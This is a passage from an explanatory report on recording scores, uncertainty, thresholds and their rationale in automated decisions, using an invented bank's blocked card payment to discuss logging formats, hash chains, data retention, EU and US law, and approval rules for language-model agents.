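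Rounding can also make a correct decision look wrong. If the threshold for blocking a payment is 0.75, a payment that scores 0.7496 goes to a reviewer. If the software stores that score as 0.75, it looks as though the payment should have been blocked. The record needs as many digits as the comparison used, and the policy has to specify what happens at exactly 0.75.

The record needs separate fields for the result of comparing the score with the threshold and for the action taken, because the two can differ. A score may cross the threshold for blocking while a rule for trusted merchants lets the payment through, or the instruction to block may never reach the card network.

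A decision record should include the reason for any missing value. The bank had no calibrated probability for this payment, and it recorded why. If the field were blank, a reader couldn't tell whether the bank had no probability or had failed to store it.

Other systems need slightly different fields. For example, the record Chandrasekaran designed for EvaluatorDPT stores the probabilities of all three answers, the threshold, and the final label.

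### The threshold rationale as a separate document

The record doesn't explain why the threshold was 0.75. That explanation belongs in the rationale for policy version P-17.

| Item | Rationale for P-17 |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold | block automatically at a score of 0.75 or more |
| Costs | 20 for a wrongful block, 5 for a review |
| Calculation | 1 − 5 ÷ 20 = 0.75 |
| Assumptions | the score is the true probability of fraud; reviewers make no mistakes and have enough time |
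| Approval | head of fraud prevention, 1 December 2025 |
| Next review | after one year, or when the model or a cost changes |

These reasons apply to every payment, even if the bank handles 100,000 a day. Copying them into every record would waste space, and the copies would eventually differ. Software writes each record in a fraction of a second, but the rationale comes from managers, who have to argue about the costs and approve the result before it applies to any payment.

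When the reasons change, the bank must create a new version of the rationale and keep the old one unchanged. Suppose the managers later conclude that a wrongful block costs 40. The threshold in the new version, P-18, is then 1 − 5 ÷ 40 = 0.875, and a payment that scores 0.80 goes to a reviewer. Anyone judging the block of 20 January still needs P-17, which was in force that day. The bank should store a hash of each rationale on the day of approval, so that nobody can change the reasons afterwards without being detected.

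Reading the two documents together can expose a fault that neither shows alone. The rationale for P-17 depends on the score being a true probability, but the record shows that nobody had calibrated model 4.1. An auditor could have questioned the block on 20 January without waiting for the calibration table, which later showed that the true share of fraud at that score was 60%.

Some evidence for a threshold changes too often to be kept in a document that managers revise once a year. Deng's FCAC procedure, for example, can produce a new threshold in every period, supported by its own audits. For such a procedure, the software should write a dated evidence entry each period, and the policy version should cite that entry.

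### The Decision Event Schema

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a general template for decision records, the Decision Event Schema (DES). Solozobov starts from the premise that model software, rule engines and monitoring tools each keep their own logs, and nothing links their entries for the same decision. DES combines this information in one record with six groups of fields.

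| Field group | Main contents |
| --- | --- |
| Decision context | what started the decision, the inputs with their sources and versions, a hash of the active settings |
| Decision logic | the model and its confidence, the rules and policy version applied, the output |
| Decision boundary | other systems that supplied or received decisions, and what happens if one fails |
| Decision quality indicators | confidence, date of last calibration, missing or outdated inputs, risk level, threshold alerts |
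| Human override record | who changed the result, from what to what, when and why |
| Temporal metadata | time, sequence number, hashes, level of detail, retention period |

Some of these fields would improve the bank's own record. DES has a place for the share of expected inputs that arrived and the age of the oldest one. If the customer's recent payments had never reached the model, the bank could see this at once without reconstructing it from the input file.

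Most fields are optional, but every record must contain these ten: the schema version, a decision ID, the type of decision, the type of logic, the output, whether a person overrode it, the time, a sequence number, the hashes and the level of detail. DES has three levels of detail, which Solozobov calls evidence tiers.

| Tier | Estimated size | Model's confidence | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
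| Lightweight | 200–500 bytes | not required | not required |
| Sampled | 2–5 KB | part of the model's entry | in an alert, if the case crossed it |
| Full | 5–20 KB | also for each component, with its calibration date | in an alert, if the case crossed it |

In the lightweight tier, the record of the blocked payment would show that it was a fraud decision made by a model and rules, that the output was "block", and that there was no override. It would also include a time, a number and a hash. Apart from protection against tampering, this adds little to the log line "payment blocked, 14:02", because it leaves out the score, the threshold and the policy version.

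Even at its higher tiers, DES has no required field for the threshold itself. It has a list for alerts about thresholds that a case crossed, so the bank could enter 0.75 there for the blocked payment. But a payment that scores 0.01 crosses neither threshold and triggers no alert, so its record wouldn't show which limit it stayed under. A bank can record the threshold without breaking the schema, because DES accepts additional quality indicators and allows a policy value among the inputs.

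A decision's label can determine whether its record includes the policy version. In the sampled and full tiers, the record of a decision labelled "hybrid" must include details of at least two of the model, the rules and the policy engine, while one labelled "ML inference" needs only the model's details. The bank's block is a hybrid because a rule compares a model's score with a threshold, but a programmer could easily label it "ML inference" and leave out the rule's details.

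The choice of tier is another weakness for this purpose. Solozobov suggests the sampled tier for decisions that cross a threshold, such as high risk or low confidence, and the lightweight tier for routine ones. A fraudulent payment that the model wrongly scores at 0.01 looks routine, so the bank would keep neither the score nor the inputs for the kind of error it most needs to study. However, Solozobov recommends at least the sampled tier for every decision of a high-risk system under EU law. The tier is also a required field, so a reader can at least tell a deliberately short record from a damaged one.

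These findings apply to the published description. Solozobov maintains the machine-readable schema separately and numbers its versions, so a bank should check the required fields in the version it installs.

DES is one researcher's proposal. He compared it with more than 25 existing formats and estimated its speed from published tests of other logging systems. He leaves a speed test of a working implementation to future work, and the paper contains no trial in a company.

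Solozobov has since applied the idea to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), he ran a reconstruction tool on one worked example from each of six logging formats for agents. Depending on the format, the tool fully recovered three to six of the seven properties that DES calls for (42.9% to 85.7%). The results show that formats differ, but they are a poor guide to how much, because the examples came with the tool rather than from real use and Solozobov classified the results alone.

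### What other formats store

In *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, Solozobov (2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that auditors can answer their questions from a record merely because it exists. For example, three widely known formats can each describe the blocked payment in detail and still omit the threshold.

| Format | Score | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
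| OPA decision log | stored if the bank sends it as an input | no field of its own; the policy revision leads to it if the bank keeps old revisions |
| OpenTelemetry, attributes for generative AI | has a field for an evaluation score and its label | no field |
| W3C PROV | stored if the bank chooses to describe it | stored if the bank chooses to describe it |
| DES | optional in the lightweight tier | only as an alert when a case crosses it |

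Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that other software consults before acting. It checks a request against written rules and returns a decision. According to OPA's *Decision Logs*, a log event includes the input, the result, the time and the policy revision. If the bank sent OPA the score of 0.80 and OPA applied the rule "block at 0.75 or more", the log would contain the 0.80 and the result "block". The 0.75 would be in the policy file, which the bank must keep for as long as anyone may ask about the payment.

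OPA allows any type of result, so the bank can write its rule to return the action together with the score, the threshold and the name of the rule. All four then appear in the log.

If a threshold changes from hour to hour, a policy can fetch the current value from another service, and OPA can log the response so that someone can replay the decision. But if this makes the event too large to upload, OPA drops the logged responses and sends the rest. The remaining entry would look normal but lack the threshold value needed to explain why the action was blocked.

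OpenTelemetry is a standard for recording what software does while it runs. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the standard's fields for language models, which have since moved to a separate repository. They include an evaluation score and a label such as "pass" or "fail". The list has no field for the threshold, so if an entry contains a score of 4.0 and the label "pass", the threshold could have been 3 or 4. OpenTelemetry warns that the direction of the scale can also vary, since a score of 1 might mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

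OpenTelemetry's fields are more useful for recording how a language model produced an estimate. They cover the randomness setting, the number of answers requested, and both the requested model and the one that responded. In OpenTelemetry's example, the software requests "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" responds, so the entry identifies the exact version.

PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a vocabulary for describing where data came from. It has three basic categories: things, activities and the people or programs responsible. For the blocked payment, the score is a thing. An activity called "scoring" produced it from the payment data and model 4.1. A second activity, "comparison", used the score and policy P-17 and produced the block. PROV can represent the score and the threshold, but a description that omits them is still valid. As Solozobov notes, PROV has no category for the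 motives behind an action, so the reason for the threshold could only appear as another document that the comparison used.

*Judgment Event Protocol (JEP)* (Wang, 2026), a newer proposal, focuses on proving who wrote an entry. It defines a minimal format for agents' decisions in which every event carries a digital signature. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, and it will expire on 29 October 2026 unless Wang renews it.

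### Payments the bank did not block

If a bank recorded only the payments it blocked, it couldn't tell how many frauds it had failed to block. In its calibration table of 1,000 payments, the bank blocked 200, of which 155 were fraudulent. From those 200 records alone, it could calculate that 77.5% of its blocks were right, but not that it had blocked 155 of 192 frauds, because the other 37 were among the payments it allowed or sent to a reviewer.

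Records of allowed payments are also useful for comparison. If a customer claims that the bank blocks people from her town more readily than others, an auditor needs records of similarly scored payments from other towns, including those the bank allowed. To predict the effect of lowering the threshold, a manager needs the scores of payments just below it.

Logging tools make it easy to discard this evidence. Open Policy Agent (OPA) lets users define rules for leaving events out of the log, and one of its sample rules drops every request that a particular policy allowed. An optional limit on events per second can also cause OPA to drop events. If the bank set such a limit and fraudsters flooded it with payments, OPA would drop events during the attack, when the bank would most want them, so the missing entries would be far from random.

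If storing every non-action is too expensive, the usual compromise is to store a random sample. The bank can send a full record of every payment to its own storage and a sample, with the sensitive fields removed, to an outside service. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes this arrangement for a commercial version of OPA. The bank must choose the sample at random, regardless of score or outcome, and store the sampling rate.

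The sampling rate matters even more if the bank deletes some of its records after learning the outcomes. Suppose it allows 98,000 payments in a day, and 980 of them turn out to be fraudulent. It keeps all 980 records and a random 5% of the 97,020 others, which is 4,851. Anyone who later counts the stored records will find a fraud rate of 16.8%. The true rate is 1%, but they can recover it only if they know that each stored legitimate payment represents twenty.

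The bank can keep the score, threshold, policy version and model version for every payment and sample only the bulky inputs. Together, the four values take up about 60 bytes in a typical text format, or 6 MB a day for 100,000 daily payments, so sampling them would save little space.

### Writing and sealing the record

The bank's software records each block in two short entries. It writes the score, threshold and intended action before it sends the instruction to block, and adds the card network's reply when that arrives. With a single entry written beforehand, the record would describe a block that never happened if the instruction failed. If the software waited until after sending the instruction to write anything, a crash could leave a block with no record.

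Writing the record before acting delays the action. Solozobov cites Faramesh, a program that checks and records each of an AI agent's actions before it happens. Its typical delay is 2.24 milliseconds, which would hardly matter for a card payment. Systems that decide much faster can write records in the background, but they lose entries if the background process fails or falls behind.

The bank can protect the record with a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash covers both its own contents and the previous entry's hash. Real systems use a procedure such as SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into a 32-byte code. To illustrate the chain, a toy version multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the score in hundredths, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous hash is set to 0.

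| Entry | Score | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2, the blocked payment | 0.80 | 10 × 1 + 80 = 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 10 × 90 + 40 = 940, remainder 67 | 67 |

Suppose an employee later changes the 0.80 to 0.90 to make the block look better justified. The calculation for entry 2 then gives 100, and the remainder of 3 doesn't match the stored 90. If the employee replaces the 90 with 3, entry 3 fails, because 10 × 3 + 40 is 70 and the stored hash is 67. The employee can also replace the 67 with 70, which makes the whole chain consistent again. Only someone who has kept a copy of the 67 can then prove the change.

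The bank should therefore regularly send its latest hash to a party it doesn't control, such as its auditor. The recipient can't learn anything about the payments from the hash, but that one hash is enough to detect a change to any earlier entry. Without an outside copy, an employee could also delete the last few entries and leave a valid chain.

A forger could easily find a false entry with a matching hash if only 97 hashes were possible, but this is practically impossible with SHA-256. A real hash also covers the whole entry, including the threshold and the policy version. DES prescribes a fixed way of writing the entry before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order would give a different hash. It also allows a digital signature, which shows who sealed the entry.

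A single chain is fairly slow because each entry has to wait for the one before it. A chain in Faramesh handled about 130 entries a second, and Solozobov estimates that it might manage 3 to 13 full DES records a second. He considers this cautious because Faramesh's entries were already fairly detailed. The bank's 100,000 payments a day average just over one a second, but it would need several parallel chains for busy hours. Faster methods arrange the hashes in a tree, so a reader can check one entry without going through all the others.

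A hash chain shows whether somebody altered an entry after it was written, but not whether the entry was true. If the software compared the score with a threshold of 0.70 but recorded the threshold as 0.75, checking the chain won't reveal the error. An intruder who takes over the system can also write false entries from then on, and the chain will still pass verification.

The chain also doesn't reveal records that were never written. Sequence numbers help if the bank assigns one to each payment when it arrives, because a lost record then leaves a gap. If the logging software assigns the numbers, a payment that never reaches it leaves no gap. Comparing the number of records with the card network's count of payments would reveal any shortfall.

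Solozobov accepts that people can also fill in required fields by rote. They may copy a calibration date from one version to the next, and reviewers may enter "OK" as the reason for every override. He suggests using the time between the system's output and the human's response as a partial warning sign, because a very short time may mean the reviewer approved the result without considering it.

### Outcomes and corrections that arrive later

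At 14:02 the bank doesn't know whether the payment is fraudulent. When it finds out, it can't add the answer to the sealed record without breaking the chain, so DES uses new entries that refer to the original decision ID. The bank's log would eventually contain three entries for the blocked payment.

| Date | Entry for decision D-48213 |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January 2026 | score 0.80, threshold 0.75, payment blocked |
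| 3 March 2026 | customer reports that the payment was genuine; merchant confirms |
| 10 March 2026 | calibration check on 1,000 past payments: 60% of those with a score of 0.80 were fraudulent |

If the bank had instead overwritten 0.80 with 0.60, the record would show a block despite a score below the threshold.

Outcomes can change too. A customer may report a payment as fraud and then remember making it. The bank should add the correction as a new entry and leave the first report in place, because somebody may have already retrained the model on it.

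An original record with "override: none" remains correct even if an employee released the payment an hour later, because the release is in a separate entry. Anyone who opens only the first entry will misunderstand the case, so the software should always display a decision together with every entry that refers to it.

### Storage, retention and personal data

Storage costs the bank little, so it has no real reason to keep less than full records. At 20 KB each, the upper end of Solozobov's estimate, full records of 100,000 payments a day take up 2 GB a day, or 730 GB a year. At 100,000 decisions a *second*, they would fill about 173 TB a day. Solozobov puts the practical limit for full records at about that rate, even with the fastest methods of protecting them, so systems near it do have a real reason to store less.

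The retention period depends on when questions are likely to come up. EU law requires logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but a customer may complain later than that, and a court case can take years. The bank also has to keep everything the record refers to. If P-17 stays in force until 30 June 2026 and the bank keeps its records for five years, it needs the rules and rationale of P-17 until 30 June 2031. The same applies to model 4.1 if anyone is to replay the decision. When the bank deletes old entries, it should keep the last hash of the deleted part so that readers can still check the rest of the chain.

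Long retention conflicts with data protection, because a payment's inputs reveal where a customer shops and travels. One option is to store a hash of each input instead of the input. An investigator who suspects that the terminal reported the wrong country can then hash "France" and "Spain" and see which matches. Each field needs its own hash, because a single hash over all the inputs would show that something differed but not which field.

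An attacker can use the same method. There are only about 200 countries, so anyone with the hash can try them all. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret. Hashing also limits what auditors can check, as Solozobov points out. If the bank has deleted the original data, an auditor can confirm that two inputs were the same but can't read either of them.

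In its decision record, the bank encrypts each customer's inputs with a separate key and hashes the encrypted version. If the customer has a right to have the data deleted, the bank destroys every copy of the key. Nobody can then read the inputs, but the hash chain stays intact. The score, threshold and policy version remain readable, though they may still count as personal data as long as the decision ID can be linked to the customer.

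The record should show when a field has been removed. Open Policy Agent does this by listing in each event the fields that a user has told it to erase or change. A reader can then tell that a missing country was deleted on purpose, rather than never given to the model.

Recording non-actions is harder to justify when the inputs are people's faces. If a police force stored the image of every passer-by whom its cameras didn't flag, it would soon hold far more faces than are on its list of suspects. It could instead store only the time, the highest match score and the threshold for each passer-by, and still see how many people scored just below the threshold. But without the images, nobody could check afterwards whether any of those people were on the list.

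## What laws and standards require to be recorded

The bank records the score, what it knows about the score's uncertainty, the threshold and, in a separate document, the reasons for the threshold. Hardly any law or standard would have required it to do so. Most texts on the subject require logs or explanations only in general terms. This section covers whether each text names any of these four items or requires something that nobody can produce without them.

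### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including credit assessment, recruitment and some police work. The bank's fraud model isn't high-risk under this list, because the entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The logging rules would cover a model that the bank used to refuse loans.

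Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to monitoring by the company that supplies it (the *provider*), and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it (the *deployer*). The article doesn't mention scores, uncertainty or thresholds.

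A lender could still conclude that it has to log them. If its refusals double in a month, whoever monitors the system has to find out whether the applicants became riskier, the model became less accurate or an employee moved the threshold, and they can't tell from a list of refusals. On this reading, the lender must log the threshold because monitoring fails without it. Another lender could read the article narrowly, log only inputs, outputs and times, and also claim to comply.

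Neither lender has to comply with Article 12 yet. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days before then and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

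Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial-services law already requires. Neither article adds to what the logs must contain.

The reasons for a threshold may belong in a different document. Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to cover the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions. A provider that builds a threshold of 0.75 into a loan model should probably explain it there. But if the lender chooses the threshold, Annex IV doesn't require the lender to explain it. The provider's instructions must also state the system's accuracy, but that figure describes many cases together and doesn't give the uncertainty about one applicant.

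### The minimum log for face searches

Article 12(3) is more specific. It applies to remote biometric identification, which includes finding people in camera footage by their faces. The system must be able to log at least the following:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that it searched
- "the input data for which the search has led to a match"
- the people who verified the result.

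Suppose a police force runs cameras at a railway station from 9:00 to 17:00 and compares 20,000 faces with a list of 500 suspects. The software reports three matches. The minimum log would contain the start and end times, the list, the three matched images and the names of the officers who checked them. It would not need to contain the similarity scores or the threshold, so an investigator couldn't tell whether the force had accepted matches at 80% or required 99%. The other 19,997 images could also be missing, including those of any suspect the software failed to recognise.

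The threshold also affects how much the force has to log, because it determines what counts as a match. Under a rule like Article 12(3), British police would have had to log the images from 56 of every 100 searches before they raised their threshold in 2024, and from 14 afterwards. Someone reading only the minimum log could not tell why the number had fallen.

Privacy is a good reason not to require recording images of people who matched nobody, but it doesn't apply to the threshold, which is one number for the whole day and identifies no one.

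Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-resistant, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. It contains no rule on signatures, hashes or access to the logs. Article 15, on accuracy and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to withstand unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. A lawyer could argue that this covers the logs, but the wording concerns the system. A hash chain is still a sensible precaution.

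### Explanations under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018, so in late 2026 it matters more for these records than the AI Act does. Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explain how these articles apply to scores.

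The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data, and it gave her the score and a rough outline of the method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

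The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave applicants without an explanation. The credit agency SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

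The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below a lender's threshold. If the lender refuses 990 of them, the score largely determines the outcome. The case is much less clear if its staff look at savings and income and refuse only 600. Telling these situations apart requires the score, the threshold and the outcome for all 1,000, including those who got a loan. A lender that stores only its refusals can't show that its staff ever departed from the score.

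The same reasoning could apply to the fraud bank's middle band, where a reviewer decides. If reviewers blocked 99% of the payments above some score, a customer could argue that the score had made the decision. The CJEU hasn't ruled on that situation, and SCHUFA involved two separate companies. It is also uncertain whether a blocked card payment affects a customer significantly enough for Article 22. A blocked payment for a coffee probably doesn't, but a traveller left without a hotel room has a better argument.

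The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), deals with the content of the explanation. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, so she couldn't tell how the refusal had come about.

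The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand it. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the score she received came from a different calculation than the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

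Neither judgment orders anyone to log a threshold, but the explanation is hard to give without a record of it. Suppose the invented bank operates in the EU and Article 22 covers its blocking of the payment. The bank might tell the customer that if the shop had been in her own country, the payment would have scored 0.70 and gone to a reviewer. To work this out in March, it needs the January inputs, the January model and the threshold of 0.75. If it used the model it retrained in February, it would be explaining a procedure it never applied to her payment.

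The other items have weaker support. The customer can request her score as personal data if the bank still has it. It is less clear whether she is entitled to the reasons for the threshold. The CJEU cites official guidelines under which a company should explain the rationale or criteria behind its decision, and the threshold is arguably one of the criteria. The guidelines don't require the company to explain why it chose 0.75 and not 0.90.

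The CJEU noted in SCHUFA that a national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to reduce errors. A lender relying on such a law would struggle to defend a score of 0.80 if only 60% of the people who received it went on to default. The lender would need calibration results to detect this gap, but the judgment doesn't require it to store an uncertainty estimate with each decision.

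The Austrian case also shows how long records may need to be kept. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained itself properly, and the calculation behind the refusal was still in dispute more than five years later, when the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025. If the company had deleted its log after six months, the minimum under the AI Act, the log would have been gone for most of that time.

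### When the threshold is a trade secret

Banks have a good reason to hide their thresholds. A fraudster who knows that the bank blocks payments scoring 0.75 or higher can make small purchases and adjust them until they score below that. Vendors may also want to keep competitors from copying their models.

In the Austrian case, the CJEU ruled that a company must give any information it considers secret to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs such interests case by case and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also held that a country can't decide this in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying people access when it would reveal a business secret.

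The bank may therefore be able to keep the 0.75 threshold from the customer, but calling it secret doesn't settle whether the bank must disclose it. If the bank never stored the threshold, it has nothing to give the authority. The authority might also decide on a partial disclosure, for example that the payment's score was well above the threshold, without revealing either number.

### American rules for audit logs and bank models

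The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Federal agencies must apply it to their information systems, and many companies use it voluntarily. Control AU-3 requires an audit record to establish six things. The bank could satisfy all six with the following entry.

| What AU-3 requires | Possible entry for the blocked payment |
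| --- | --- |
| type of event | payment blocked |
| time | 20 January 2026, 14:02:07 UTC |
| place | payment server 12 |
| source | fraud-screening service |
| outcome | block confirmed by the card network |
| people or things involved | the card account and the merchant |

This is more informative than "payment blocked, 14:02", but it still lacks all four items. AU-3 comes from computer security, where investigators mainly need to know who did what to which system. An extension, AU-3(1), has each organisation define additional contents, so an agency can add the score, the threshold and the policy version. SP 800-53 is clearer than Article 12 about protecting logs, because a separate control, AU-9, requires organisations to protect them against unauthorised changes and deletion.

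American bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that articles may still cite as current. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents.

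The guidance doesn't mention decision records. It uses the phrase "performance thresholds" for limits on how far a model's predictions may stray from real outcomes before the bank considers adjusting the model. A compliance officer who searched the document for "threshold" could easily mistake these for thresholds that trigger an action, such as the 0.75 at which a payment is blocked.

It is debatable whether the guidance covers the blocking rule. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Checking whether 0.80 is at least 0.75 is simple arithmetic, but the bank derived 0.75 from the costs of its mistakes, which is an economic argument, so the rule may count as part of the model. If so, there would be a stronger case for exempting a threshold copied from a colleague than one that was calculated.

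Two passages in the guidance come closer to requiring reasons. Under the first, those who validate a model should document its key choices, assumptions and qualitative judgements, which could include the threshold. The second describes it as sound practice for a bank to document and justify any changes it makes to a vendor's model to suit its own needs. Under this advice, a bank would have to explain lowering a vendor's default threshold from 0.9 to 0.75, but not keeping the default.

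The regulators also withdrew some older and more specific advice. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinds a bulletin on credit scoring (OCC, 1997) that recommended clear guidelines on who may override a credit score and under what circumstances. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), from the agency that insures American bank deposits, refers to "cut-off scores consistent with the bank's risk appetite". An examiner could reasonably use that phrase to ask where a cut-off came from, although the passage concerns lending, not blocked payments.

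One American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the score to be disclosed, though only for credit. A lender that relies on a consumer's credit score when refusing a loan must tell the applicant the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered it. The lender doesn't have to disclose its cut-off, so an applicant may learn that she scored 640 on a scale from 300 to 850 without learning whether she needed 645 or 720.

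### Standards still in draft

Companies that find Article 12 too vague can look to technical standards. The most relevant is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems. A vote on the draft ran from November 2025 to February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). The standard had reached the final-draft stage by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September. According to StandICT.eu's summary, the standard will provide common capabilities, requirements and "a supporting information model for logging of events". The summary mentions none of the four items, but one this short might not list individual fields.

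A European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German engineering association VDE, lists the standard's topics, including choosing events to log through risk management, supporting the deployer's monitoring, and special provisions for remote biometric identification. These provisions could fill the gap in Article 12(3) if they added the threshold and the similarity score. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duties begin.

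Following such standards is voluntary, but once the EU formally recognises one, authorities presume that a company that follows it complies with the parts of the AI Act the standard covers. Most providers will probably log thresholds if the final standard includes them, but will have little legal incentive to do so if it doesn't.

### Whether the general wording is a problem

The table shows how each text treats the four items as of October 2026.

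| Text | Status | Score | Uncertainty | Threshold | Reasons for the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 12(1) and (2) | applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | not named | not named | not named | not named; Annex IV may cover the provider's reasons |
| AI Act, Article 12(3), face searches | applies from December 2027 | not named | not named | not named | not named |
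| GDPR, with the two rulings | in force | on request, if stored | not named | indirectly, if the explanation depends on it | unsettled |
| NIST SP 800-53, AU-3 | binding on US federal agencies | only if the agency adds it | only if the agency adds it | only if the agency adds it | not named |
| US guidance on model risk | in effect, not enforceable | not named | for the model as a whole | not named | possibly, as a key modelling choice |
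| Fair Credit Reporting Act | in force | yes, for credit scores | no | no | no |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | final draft | not in the summary | not in the summary | not in the summary | not in the summary |

General wording has advantages. A recruitment system that ranks 500 applicants and shows the list to an employer may have no threshold, so a mandatory threshold field would invite meaningless entries. A language model may have no single score. The American regulators point out that practices that work at one bank may not suit another. A duty defined by its purpose can also require more than a fixed list, because companies tend to treat a list as the most they have to do.

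A company may log whatever its software already produces and claim that this complies with the law. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors don't satisfy Article 12 in high-risk work that people and AI do together, because they don't capture failures of delegation and oversight. Courts may or may not accept this reading. Either way, the paper's list of usual log contents omits the threshold, so a company that logged everything on it couldn't show why a score of 0.80 led to a block.

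The case for general wording is weak for the score and the threshold. Lawmakers could require both numbers whenever an action depends on comparing them. Such a rule would apply to card payments, face searches and satellites, but not to the recruiter's ranked list. The EU wrote the list in Article 12(3) for one technology, so the need to suit many technologies can't explain why it omits the threshold. The sheriff's office in Washington County said it used no threshold, and a force in that position could record that fact.

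A duty to record uncertainty or reasons would be harder to write. Uncertainty takes a different form for each method, and a phrase like SpaceX's "very conservative" could easily satisfy a duty to give reasons. A regulator who wants more has to specify what the reasons must contain, such as the assumed costs, the data and the name of the person who approved the number.

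## Language-model agents that take many steps

On 3 March the customer complains about the blocked payment. Suppose the bank gives her case to an agent, in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. In about twenty steps, the agent finds the decision record, messages the merchant to check whether the sale was genuine, reads the reply, marks the payment as legitimate in the bank's files, and emails the customer.

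The fraud model compared one score, 0.80, with one threshold, 0.75. At each of its twenty steps, the agent can go ahead or ask a member of staff, and it may do either without computing a score. When it asks may instead depend on a sentence in a prompt, a permission rule, or the output of a second model.

### Where the threshold is

The simplest threshold is an instruction such as "ask if unsure", which has no numerical value for the bank to record. The language model interprets "unsure" anew at each step, so a new version of the model may ask less often under the same instruction. The bank can store the exact prompt, the model version and whether the agent asked. It can also have the agent state its confidence as a number, although how reliable that number is depends heavily on the model. To find out where the threshold lies in practice, the bank would have to run the agent on many past complaints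 with known answers and compare the ones it handled alone with the ones it asked about.

A condition written in words is easier to check if it refers to an event. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) shows the log of an email agent that must get approval "after email is generated". A language model judges whether this has happened, and the log contains its verdict and its reason, which cites an event at 08:24:37 that a reader can look up. If the condition had been "if the email might upset the customer", the log could contain an equally fluent reason with nothing to check it against. The example illustrates a proposed framework and doesn't come from a deployed system.

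A permission rule depends on the action, and sets a threshold on its stakes. The bank might let the agent read any decision record, require approval for every email to a customer, and forbid refunds. This kind of threshold is the easiest to replay, because anyone with the action and the right version of the rule can repeat the check. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes logging each version of these rules, along with every human decision to approve, change or refuse an action.

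The third option is a classifier that reviews each proposed action and allows or blocks it. If the classifier computes a score, the bank can store the score and the threshold, as it does for payments. If the classifier is a language model that answers only "allow" or "block", there may be no score to store.

| Threshold | What the bank can record | What may be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Ask if unsure" in a prompt | the prompt, the model version, any stated confidence, whether the agent asked | the value of the threshold |
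| Permission rule | the rule and its version, the exact action, the result | how sure the agent was |
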